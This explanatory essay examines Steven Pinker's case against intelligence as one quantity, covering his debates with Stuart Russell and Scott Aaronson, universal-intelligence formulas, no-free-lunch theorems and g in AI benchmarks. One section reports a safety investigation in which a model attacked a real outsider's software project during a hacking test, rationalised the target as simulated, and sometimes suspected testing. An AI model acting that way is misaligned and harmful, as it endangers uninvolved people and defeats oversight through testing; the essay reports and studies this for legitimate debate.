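# Steven Pinker's case against intelligence as a single, all-powerful quantity

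## What does Steven Pinker say intelligence is?

Steven Pinker is a cognitive psychologist at Harvard who has studied language and vision and written popular books on the mind and human progress. He holds that thinking is a kind of computation and that the mind is a collection of specialised parts, each suited to its own sort of problem. *How the Mind Works* (1997) presented this view to general readers. Since the mid-2010s he has applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). Many people who worry about AI expect a "superintelligence", a machine far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Pinker finds the idea obscure because he does not think intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more and more of.

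Pinker makes his case mainly in three texts, which share whole paragraphs. Pinker's *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) was his answer to that year's annual question, about machines that think, on Edge, an online forum for scientists and writers. Chapter 19 of *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his book in defence of progress, expanded the argument, and Popular Science published an adaptation, *We’re told to fear robots*, the same spring. Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* reworked the material for the anthology *Possible Minds* (2019). He returned to the subject in exchanges with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022 and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander in 2026.

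### The potion and the two fallacies

In 1997 Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to attain goals in the face of obstacles" by making decisions that follow rational, truth-obeying rules. In the passage, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he draws on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI. They say an intelligent system specifies a goal, compares the present situation with it, and applies operations that reduce the difference. Someone locked out of the house does this by trying the back door and then phoning a neighbour for the spare key.

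Pinker's essay in *Possible Minds* describes intelligence the same way, but in more physical terms. Knowledge consists of patterns in matter or energy that stand in systematic relations with the world. Reasoning consists of physical operations that transform those patterns while preserving the relations. Purpose is control guided by the difference between the current state of things and the state the system is set to bring about. This account includes no special substance that makes something intelligent, and it separates the mechanism for having goals from the mechanism for reasoning. Pinker's two complaints about the AI debate are based on these two features.

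He thinks that people who fear superintelligence have gone back to treating intelligence as a special substance. In Popular Science, he wrote that they imagine it as a "wish-granting potion that agents possess in different amounts". He traces this image to the Great Chain of Being, the old European doctrine that ranks everything from stones, plants and animals up through people and angels to God. They reason that humans used their greater intelligence to domesticate or exterminate animals, so a machine with more intelligence than humans will do the same to us. It will also use its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, at a speed nobody can match. To Pinker, this makes as much sense as worrying that jet planes will one day swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles.

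Pinker says one mistake in the forecast is to confuse intelligence with motivation. In 2015 he defined intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal", and he kept that definition in 2018 and 2019. On his account, the goal comes from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, which is a competition, so human reasoning comes with urges to dominate rivals and amass resources. A designed machine need not have those urges, and could just as easily resemble the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*, altruistic creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

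Most researchers who worry about AI accept this separation of intelligence from goals, which they call the orthogonality thesis. Pinker regards that as a fancy name for David Hume's point that reason cannot choose its own ends. The separation offers little comfort, though, because it implies that being clever does not make a machine want what people want, any more than it makes the machine want power.

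Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, pressed Pinker on this in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Russell said he knew of no serious thinker on extinction risk who attributed it to an AI's will to dominate. The worry he described, which he credited to the researcher Steve Omohundro, is that a strong enough optimiser will try to get more computing power and resources whatever its goal, because they help with almost any goal.

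Pinker had already answered a related claim, that any goal-seeking machine must protect its own existence. He pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee that stings dies for the sake of the colony. The bee is a fair counterexample to the idea that every intelligent system puts survival first, but it does not refute Omohundro's argument, which depends only on resources being useful for most goals.

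The other mistake Pinker finds is to treat intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency" that could solve any problem if there were enough of it. He describes it instead as "a contraption of gadgets", by which he means modules that acquire, or are programmed with, the knowledge needed to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People have gadgets for finding food, winning friends, charming mates, bringing up children and moving around. Engineers may build computers that share some human abilities, such as recognising faces, lack others, such as charming mates, and do things no person can, such as simulating the climate. Different problems require different knowledge. In the 2015 essay he compared this with transport, where inventing the car did not require duplicating the horse.

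Pinker's inference from separate problems to separate gadgets has a gap. Raising a child and forecasting rain certainly take different knowledge, but Pinker allows that a gadget may acquire its knowledge, and he does not say how wide a range one learning gadget can cover. In 2018 he filled the gap with examples. A photo-captioning program had labelled an impending plane crash "An airplane is parked on the tarmac", and the slightest change in the scoring rules could defeat a game-playing program. He called such systems idiot savants. These examples were good evidence about the programs of the day, but later programs could differ.

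### From one definition to many intelligences

Pinker gave a fuller definition in the exchange that Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. He suggested that intelligence, defined in terms of mechanism rather than magic, is something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A reader quoted in *just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) pointed out that John McCarthy, another founder of AI, had defined it in almost the same words decades earlier. The same post adds that, on this definition, intelligence is a relation between a device and the surroundings in which it operates.

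The new wording drops the requirement of novelty and adds the environment. Goals come from outside the system. No real system resembles Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle and calculates everything else from them. So each system can attain only certain goals in certain environments, using whatever it knows about those environments. Pinker infers that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.

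Pinker's definition is hard to dispute as a way of counting tasks, but it leaves open whether a single mechanism can serve a wide range of goals and environments. One locksmith can open a great many doors, even if each has a different lock. Whether one mechanism can have a similar range depends on how minds and machines turn out to work.

### Do goals really lie outside intelligence?

The hardest test of the definition is a newer set of warnings about machines that have no ambitions of their own but carry out their instructions too well. In one example, a machine told to control the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, a machine told to make paper clips turns everything within reach, including people, into paper clips. Researchers call this the value alignment problem.

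Pinker considers these stories self-refuting. They assume designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also assume a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. In Popular Science, he writes that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an add-on that engineers might forget to install. He says the same of interpreting what a speaker intends. In the podcast he went further and called an optimiser that pursued a single goal "self-evidently unintelligent".

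This is hard to reconcile with his first point. If goals are extraneous to intelligence, a machine with one goal can pursue it with any degree of skill. We can then infer the machine's goal from the flooded town, but not how clever it was.

Russell objected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves as we would wish. That definition rules out the danger, but engineers still have to find out how to build such a machine. Pinker had already argued that even stupid artefacts serve several goals at once. A car, for example, has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell called the contrast between one goal and many a red herring, because any set of goals amounts to a ranking of possible outcomes from better to worse. A machine can optimise that ranking as single-mindedly as it would optimise paper clips, so the danger depends on whether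 the ranking matches the one people actually have.

Suppose a machine controls 100 units of water behind a dam. Its designers listed two goods, irrigation for farms and supply for households, but forgot the flow that keeps the river alive downstream. Let each of the three be worth the square root of the water it receives, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Call the amounts for farms, households and the river *f*, *h* and *r*, where *f* + *h* + *r* = 100.

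The machine maximises √*f* + √*h*. Water left in the river adds nothing to that sum, while water sent to a farm does, so the best plan is *f* = 50, *h* = 50, *r* = 0, which scores about 14.1. The people who live there also value the river, and they rank plans by √*f* + √*h* + √*r*. By that measure the machine's plan still scores 14.1, but an even three-way split would have scored 17.3. The trade gets more lopsided as the river empties, and taking the last unit raises the machine's score by 0.07 while lowering the residents' by 0.93.

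The machine had two goals from the start and balanced them perfectly. It met Pinker's 2022 definition of intelligence, which requires only using information to attain a goal in an environment. Adding the river as a third term in its objective would fix this case, but the harm would then fall on something else the designers had forgotten. Russell gave the colour of the sky as an example. Nobody lists it among human values because nobody is proposing to change it, but people would be very upset if a machine turned the sky orange with pink stripes. He said that even a list of a thousand terms would probably leave out a million more.

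The result depends on the unlisted good competing with the listed ones for the same resource, and on the machine controlling all of that resource. If the farms needed a living river, the machine would leave some water in it to support the farms. Russell claimed that optimisers push unlisted goods to extremes "under fairly general algebraic conditions", not that they always do.

Pinker's position can be made consistent if the machine has many goals. A machine that satisfies one goal while wrecking the rest is bad at attaining its goals, so he can call it unintelligent without adding an unstated requirement to his definition. But this works only for goods that are already among the machine's goals, and nobody made protecting the river a goal of the machine at the dam. In that case the designers were the stupid ones, and Pinker's best answer shifts the argument to them.

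Pinker answers that no competent engineer would build such a system or give it power. In 2015 he thought the common sense that went into food processors and table saws would be enough, with people "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". In 2020 he conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers, but he still found it absurd that anyone would hand control of the planet's infrastructure to an optimiser with a vague goal and no testing. He said the sensible course is to build tools that solve specific problems.

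Russell offered evidence against this claim about engineers and companies. Intel tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and missed a bug. Facebook ran its feeds to maximise clicks and later dropped that objective. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, told Russell that only someone extremely stupid would deploy a powerful system with an incorrect objective. When Russell asked why Facebook had dropped clicks, LeCun answered that it was the incorrect objective.

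The Facebook case is the stronger of the two, since capable people put a wrong objective into a system that reached billions. It also supports Pinker's view a little, because the company noticed and changed course, which is how he expects engineering to work. Pinker and Russell disagreed less about the forecast than about the argument. Russell did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings.

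### Understanding a wish and acting on it

Pinker says a robot that hears "Kill the light" and shoots out the lamp belongs in a television comedy, because a machine clever enough to be dangerous would know what the speaker meant. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is about a test of hacking skill in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software project of a real person uninvolved in the test. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often continued the attack in situations where, asked separately, it answered that attacking would harm a real person.

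So a model can give the right answer about what people would want and still act against it. This undercuts Pinker's reassurance that a machine able to grasp our intentions will not disregard them. But his underlying claim, that reading intentions is part of intelligence, may well be true, and no experiment on one model's conduct could show otherwise. The result even fits Pinker's distinction between thinking and wanting, since knowing what people want is different from being motivated by it.

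It is less clear how much the model understood during the task. In many of the runs in which it attacked, its written reasoning never mentioned possible harm. When asked whether the target was real, it often argued that the person was simulated, using arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues judged invalid. All the invalid arguments they catalogued supported that conclusion. A defender of Pinker could call this a lapse of intelligence, because the model failed to use its knowledge when it mattered. That reply is somewhat persuasive for the bad inferences. But if it were extended to every harmful act, it would be open to Russell's complaint that "intelligent" has come to mean "well behaved".

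The evidence comes only from cybersecurity exercises. Mythos 5 was the worst of the eight models in a wider simulated test. It tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and none for Anthropic's later Opus 5.5. The newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested, so the investigators could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Pinker expects testing to catch faults like these before they matter. Testing did catch this one, and no harm resulted, but by then the test had reached a stranger's project.

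## Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Pinker said that in many discussions you could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "miracle" and the sentence would read the same. People imagine a machine that cures cancer or ends war in the Middle East, and assume the ability will exist without describing what it would consist of.

Pinker made his complaint more precise in June 2022, on Aaronson's blog, where he called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Pinker found most accounts of it either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" undefined, and the mystical accounts describe a clairvoyant power to solve any problem. He added that no logician had ever outlined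 a normative model of general intelligence, a standard for what an ideally intelligent agent would do.

A month later, Aaronson published another essay by Pinker in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. It replied to the writer Sarah Constantin, who had argued from g, the statistical factor behind people's scores on different mental tests. Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's "superpower". He argued that no single physiology produces flight, X-ray vision, cold breath and near-invulnerability, even though anyone can define a superpower as that set of abilities and would recognise it on sight. Giving athletes more steroids won't produce it either. Machines do fly and see X-rays, but they use a different technology for each. Pinker thinks superintelligence is also a list of abilities joined only in our imagination.

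Pinker argues that nobody has defined superintelligence, that no single mechanism lies behind it, and that nobody will ever build it. A reply to one of these claims may not answer the others.

### From the Go board to the world

Russell agreed that intelligence has no single scale, but he said it doesn't need one. People who say that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees are speaking broadly. Russell thought chimpanzees were better than people at some things, such as remembering strings of digits, but still stood little chance against us overall. The comparison makes sense because it holds under most ways of weighting the abilities. Chimpanzees would come out ahead only if digit memory counted for almost everything. But the comparison doesn't justify looking at a squirrel and a human and imagining "even more of that", which is what Pinker objects to.

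To explain generality, Russell started with the board game Go, which machines already play better than people. A Go player sees the whole board, knows all the rules, chooses among a couple of hundred legal moves and finishes after a couple of hundred turns. Russell suggested dropping these conditions while keeping the decisions superhuman.

The machine has to infer any hidden part of the situation from evidence gathered over time, and if nobody supplies the rules, it has to learn them as it goes. The number of choices also grows. Russell counted about 600 muscles in the human body, each of which could act perhaps ten times a second. People make plans that last for years, and at that rate a plan passes a trillion muscle movements after a little over five years. A machine that still decided well under all these conditions could outmanoeuvre a human general or chief executive.

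Each step covers a class of problems. Learning to act on partial information is useful in poker, medicine and war, while mastering chess with three queens is useful for little else. Russell admitted that the notion of generality "still needs to be worked out", and that most definitions amount to saying that humans are general because they can do what humans do. He called superhuman decision-making across the board conceivable but not necessarily plausible.

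Pinker could reply that each step needs its own gadget, one for estimating what is hidden, another for learning rules and another for making long plans. He may be right, but a machine with all those gadgets, each better than ours, would still be a superintelligence, because superintelligence is defined by performance, however many mechanisms produce it. His complaint is a stronger objection to forecasts that assume improving one ability will improve the rest.

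### Einstein, a thousand times faster

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence either. Instead, he imagined a computer that simulates Albert Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, but a thousand times faster, starting with what Einstein knew about physics in 1904. The computer would do a year of Einstein's thinking in just under nine hours and a decade of it in less than four days. In Aaronson's example, it therefore discovers special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later.

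Aaronson then adds simulations of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen and of Pinker himself, all equally fast and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. People would have little intellectual work left except to understand and carry out what the machines produced. He thinks this is enough to call the machines superintelligent.

The example rests on the premise that thinking is computation, which Pinker has defended for decades. If a brain computes, another device can in principle run the same computation faster. Nobody knows how to copy a brain in such detail, and Aaronson did not expect AI to arrive that way. He chose a copy of a real mind to avoid assuming anything that might be impossible.

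Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein was wrong about quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he declared that only a world government could prevent mankind's self-destruction. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombing unless it submitted to a world government. Pinker's point is that a brilliant mind is a system that does particular things in particular ways, so speeding it up would produce the same bad advice sooner and would not make it good at everything.

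Pinker's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks genius in physics carries over to statecraft. It works less well against Aaronson's whole group, whose members are brilliant at different things. A superintelligence has to be far better than people, who also give bad advice about world peace, but it doesn't have to be infallible. Pinker also doubted that a faster Einstein would speed up science by much, but a machine that had to wait for experiments could still out-think every human physicist.

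### Recognising a thing and building it

In the July exchange, Aaronson noticed that he and Pinker were using "coherent" differently. Aaronson calls an idea coherent if we could recognise the thing if we met it. By that standard a perpetual motion machine is coherent, though nobody can build one, but a square circle is not. Pinker had granted that people could recognise a superintelligence, but denied that this made it coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable". Aaronson called this a big departure from what he had thought Pinker was saying.

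The new position is harder to defend. A perpetual motion machine would break the laws of thermodynamics, whereas Pinker's point that no real system is Laplace's demon rules out omniscience but not a machine much more capable than people.

Aaronson also gave a reason to think that intelligence could exceed the human level. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited energy supply all restricted the size of the human brain. Evolution also did not shape it for tasks with no survival value, such as algebraic number theory. A computer in a warehouse faces none of these limits, so it would be a strange coincidence if human brains had come close to the best that physics allows. The argument does not show how far intelligence could exceed the human level, or whether present methods will get it there.

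Every healthy adult combines modest versions of the abilities on the superintelligence list, which weakens the comparison with Superman, since nobody has ever met a being with even a feeble version of all his powers. People learn languages, do sums, plan journeys and read each other's faces, all with one brain of about the same size, so whatever joins these abilities in us is real.

Pinker then clarified that by "incoherent" he meant that superintelligence matches no single phenomenon in the world. Aaronson replied by imagining a 19th-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult sums. The sceptic could reasonably ask what those jobs have in common and why one device should do them all, yet the general-purpose computer does. Pinker could argue that the example partly supports him, because programmers had to write separate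 software for each job. It shows that one machine can have many different abilities, but not that one program can acquire them.

Pinker's last point was about incentives. Forecasters in the 1960s promised nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, but engineers have never delivered them because they would be very hard to build and of doubtful use. Pinker asked who would want to duplicate a whole human when it is hard enough to make a tool that does one thing well. Aaronson thought much of this depended on timescale. Pinker's question is fair for investors, but a machine can be a coherent idea even if nobody has a reason to build it.

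### A formula for general intelligence

Pinker's claim that intelligence lacks a normative model is the easiest to check. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), 15 years before he made the claim. Drawing on experts' definitions of human intelligence, they defined intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is close to Pinker's own 2022 definition, except that he counts a separate intelligence for each goal and environment, while Legg and Hutter add up the results.

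In their set-up an agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The environment decides what to reward, so the goal comes from outside the agent, as Pinker says it must. An agent's intelligence is then

Σ 2^(−K) × V,

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is never more than 1. *K* is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

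Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Agents that assume simple patterns should do well on average, so simple environments get more weight.

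Suppose there are only three environments, with *K* = 1, 2 and 3. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The last column of the table gives the heaviest weight to the most complex environment instead.

| Agent | Score at K = 1 | Score at K = 2 | Score at K = 3 | Total | Total with weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5375 | 0.2375 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
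| All-round winner | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.731 | 0.619 |

The specialist narrowly beats the generalist under Legg and Hutter's weights and loses badly when the weights are reversed. Neither agent has changed, so which one is more intelligent depends on the weights chosen. The all-round winner does better in every environment, so it comes first whatever the weights are.

Real specialists tend to score lower than the one in the table because their specialities are complex. Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic trial-and-error learner, since chess carries little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is a normative model of general intelligence, so Pinker is wrong to claim that there is none. But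 no computer can run AIXI, and none can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out *K* in general.

Critics have objected to the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, a 2019 paper on ways of comparing agents, points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the definition.

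The most damaging criticism came from Hutter himself. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so *K* depends on which "reference machine" runs the programs. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. Leike and Hutter proved that the effect can be arbitrarily large in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They imagined a world where the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none, and chose a machine that gives this world nearly all the weight, so that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its first action. Depending on the machine, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum, and AIXI can score close to zero.

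Leike and Hutter called the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody had found a principled way to choose a natural one. They also showed that no agent can do best in every computable environment. Whenever two agents act differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice forever and punishes the other's. The table can have an overall winner only because it has just three environments.

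This supports Pinker's view that intelligence is not a single quantity independent of the tasks we choose. It is a much weaker objection to the idea of superintelligence, which concerns the limited set of intellectual tasks that people actually do. The proofs don't rule out a machine that beats us at nearly all of them.

### No free lunch

A more general mathematical result seems to favour Pinker. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) studied algorithms that search for the best option by trying options one after another. They proved that any two such algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so if one beats another on some problems, it must lose by as much on the rest. Even blind guessing does as well on average as the cleverest method. Nick Nolan, commenting on Aaronson's blog, cited these theorems in support of Pinker.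 According to Legg and Hutter, a critic named Edmonds had used them to argue that universal intelligence is impossible.

Suppose an oil company can drill at three sites. A and B are neighbours, and C is far away. Each site either has oil or is dry, which makes eight possible maps. The company drills A first. One geologist would drill B next if A has oil and C if A is dry. Another would do the reverse. Across the eight maps, each geologist finds oil with the second well exactly four times.

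Real oil fields spread underground, so neighbouring sites tend to match. If A and C each have an even chance of being wet, and B matches A 80% of the time, the first geologist now strikes oil with her second well 65% of the time and her rival 35%. The theorem still holds, but the company no longer faces all eight maps equally often. Her rule of looking near a success and moving away from a failure would also help someone hunting for mushrooms or fish. So one method can work in several unrelated trades if their problems share a pattern.

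The no free lunch theorem's average gives most of its weight to problems with no pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain this in terms of compression. Few random strings of bits can be described much more briefly than by writing them out, and at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real data usually compress well. Legg and Hutter similarly replied to their critic that their measure does not give all environments equal weight, though they allowed that some other theorem might still limit the agents that a computer can run.

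David Wolpert, who proved the theorem with Macready, agrees that it doesn't imply all problems are equally likely, but he thinks people often draw the wrong lesson from this. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he argues that showing some problems are more likely than others doesn't tell you which algorithm to use. Besides knowing that the maps are uneven, the oil company has to know that neighbours tend to match, because if they tended to differ the rival would win. Wolpert also objects that proofs using Occam's razor to get round the theorems assume from the start that simple patterns are more likely.

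An algorithm can be general only to the extent that its assumptions fit many of the problems it is given. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether neural networks designed for computer vision could handle other kinds of data. They rearranged tables of data about advertising clicks and airline delays as images and gave them to the networks. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones. They argue that networks of many kinds are biased towards simple patterns, and that real problems in very different fields tend to have such patterns.

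Pinker is right that different problems require different knowledge. A vision network, for example, still needs data about flights before it can predict delays. But the same kind of learner can often acquire the knowledge each problem requires.

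## Do different mental abilities rise together, in animals and in AI?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and proposed that a single quantity, g, explained it. A similar pattern in animals and AI models would be awkward for Pinker, because there is no obvious reason why skills that belong to separate gadgets would improve together.

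Suppose many people take four tests, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0 would mean that one score doesn't help predict the other, and a correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly. If the scores are put on a common scale, so that each test has a variance (a measure of how widely people's scores spread) of 1, the total variance is 4. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of tests that captures as much of this total as possible. These four tests are interchangeable, so the best combination weights them equally. The variance it captures, called its eigenvalue, is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is 62.5% of the total. The other three components capture 12.5% each. If the tests were unrelated, each of the four components would capture 25%.

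Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, writes that the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in people's test scores. He also notes that versions of g from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95, so g depends little on who wrote the questions.

### What g measures in people

Pinker defends IQ and g as ways of comparing people, but he told Aaronson in July 2022 that g is "completely irrelevant to AI". He thinks it probably reflects the general fitness of a brain, such as how fast its nerves transmit and how much tissue it has. In June he had compared g to horsepower, which is a meaningful number but doesn't explain how cars move. He also compared it to a magazine's overall rating of a car and to the total score in a pentathlon. Better swimmers may also be better fencers and shooters on average, but the total doesn't explain how bodies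 work, and imagining a superathlete with an extremely high score doesn't teach anyone how to build anything.

Sarah Constantin objected, in Aaronson's summary, that Pinker had already conceded too much. If g is a real feature of human minds and correlates with physical traits such as cortical thickness, she asked, why should it stop making sense just beyond the smartest person who happens to have lived? Her argument was about minds well past the human maximum and did not depend on infinite ones.

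Pinker answered that g describes differences among people within the narrow range they occupy. He pointed out that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, it had existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than anyone. Those programs couldn't drive a car or cure cancer. This is a good reason not to interpret a machine's IQ score as we would a person's, but it leaves open whether different abilities rise together in machines that weren't built for a single test.

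We can't tell from the human correlations whether g has one cause or many. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that tests will correlate as long as they draw on overlapping sets of small causes. Suppose a mind has 100 independent processes, each strong in some people and weak in others, and each of our four tests uses 50 of them, picked at random. Any two tests then share about 25 processes, half of what each one uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. The first component again accounts for 62.5% of the variance, although this mind has no general ability. Another explanation Krakauer lists is that abilities help one another grow as a child develops.

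Thomson's model fits Pinker's view because it has many parts and no master ability. But it doesn't rule out extrapolation past the human range, since anything that strengthened most of the 100 processes at once would raise all four scores and could keep raising them.

### Rats, primates and birds

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that g is not unique to humans. He said that psychologists have found a similar factor linking the abilities of rats, that Reader, Hager and Laland found one in primates, and that MacLean and colleagues extended a similar finding to birds. He concluded that chimpanzees really are smarter than mice or ants, and suggested that the difference may be due to little more than the number of neurons.

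The rat studies compare individuals of one species, as human IQ research does, so they explain why one rat learns faster than another. A factor across species comes from comparing whole species, and is more relevant to Pinker's argument because he makes fun of people for ranking animals on a single scale. If evolution had given each species only gadgets for its own way of life, a species that was good at one kind of problem would have no particular tendency to be good at others.

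Thomson's objection also applies to the cross-species result, since a bigger brain may have more of many different parts. The result also depends on the choice of tasks. Primates will rank highly on problems that suit animals with hands and good eyesight, while certain birds might do better at finding seeds buried months earlier. So the animal evidence weakens the idea that abilities evolve independently, but it doesn't identify a mechanism that a machine could have more of.

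### One large factor in AI

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, in place of exam papers. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this with models from a public leaderboard, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used data from the same leaderboard. Krakauer collected published scores.

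| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance the largest factor explains | After allowing for release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 settings | 12 | 74.5% of shared variance | 59.6% of shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total | 77% of total |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% of total | – |

Zhu's percentages leave out variance specific to a single benchmark, so they are not quite comparable with the others. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance and that up to three factors were larger than chance would produce.

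These shares are higher than the human ones, but that doesn't make AI more general than people, because the models come from different years and newer ones are better at nearly everything. A class of six-year-olds and adults taking the same tests would also produce a very large g. The research group Epoch AI gives this warning about its own data in *Benchmark scores are well correlated*.

Release date alone can produce a large first component. Suppose it accounts for half the variance on each of four benchmarks, and the remaining variance on each is unrelated to that on the others. Each pair of benchmarks will then correlate at 0.5, and the first component will again account for 62.5% of the total variance. Krakauer found that release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on the benchmarks in his main analysis.

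The last column of the table is therefore the more informative one. In Krakauer's data, all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively after he removed the trend, at 0.71 on average, so models that did well for their date on one benchmark usually did well for their date on the others. Zhu's correction is much less certain, because the margin of error around the estimated fall of 14.9 percentage points includes both no fall and a fall twice as large. Removing the trend also removes real progress, because better training methods arrive with the newer models.

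Some specialisation remains under the large factor. When Krakauer removed the first component, competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code. Most of the other correlations became negative, which he took as evidence of hidden specialisation. However, much of this negative correlation results from the calculation itself. Subtracting a component that weights five tests almost equally pushes the average leftover correlation to about −0.25 even if no model specialises, and his average was −0.24. The two positive correlations are better evidence of specialisation, though they rest on only 19 models.

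Zhu tested the single factor by predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. For four benchmarks of paid professional work and multi-step tool use, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but the gain disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, so the extra factors help only a little.

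Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found one large component and a borderline second one. Models that scored high on the second were good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps by itself, and weak at vision and mathematics. This second component is the "Claudiness" of the title, named after Anthropic's Claude models.

Pinker's comparison with cars is a serious rival explanation for all this. A carmaker that spends more on the engine usually spends more on the suspension and the stereo too, and an AI company with a larger budget can pay for better training in every subject. Correlations among finished models can't show whether improving one skill improves another. Testing this requires leaving a subject out of the training. Suppose a company trained two copies of a model in the same way, except that it gave one no material about hacking. If that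 copy hacked almost as well as the other, most of the skill would have come from elsewhere, perhaps from better programming and reasoning. Pinker's comparison leaves out this kind of spillover, since a better engine does nothing for the stereo. But one broad gadget for understanding software could still explain the result, because breaking into programs and writing them require much of the same knowledge.

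### Pinker's forecasts

In 2018 Pinker called AI programs idiot savants, which fairly described most of them. His later predictions are easier to check. In June 2022, on Aaronson's blog, he discussed whether larger versions of OpenAI's GPT models would stop making the silly mistakes that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis kept finding. Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", arguing that enormous amounts of training text could at best make up for the lack of a world model, an internal picture of how things work.

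One mistake Alexander recalls from that debate was failing to say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. GPT-4 got this right, and later models solved far harder problems. Pinker's doubt was wrong about this kind of blunder. He had hedged it, though, and he admitted in the same essay that his intuitions about what large networks could do had already proved wrong.

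He also wrote that even if each new model avoided the last one's blunders, this would not show that people use language the way GPT does, or that the models were approaching "Artificial General Intelligence (whatever that is)". The first claim is reasonable, since an aeroplane can fly faster than a bird without flying the way birds do. The second makes his position hard to test. A critic who treats blunders as evidence that a mechanism is missing should give some weight to their disappearance, even if it doesn't prove that AGI is a sound idea.

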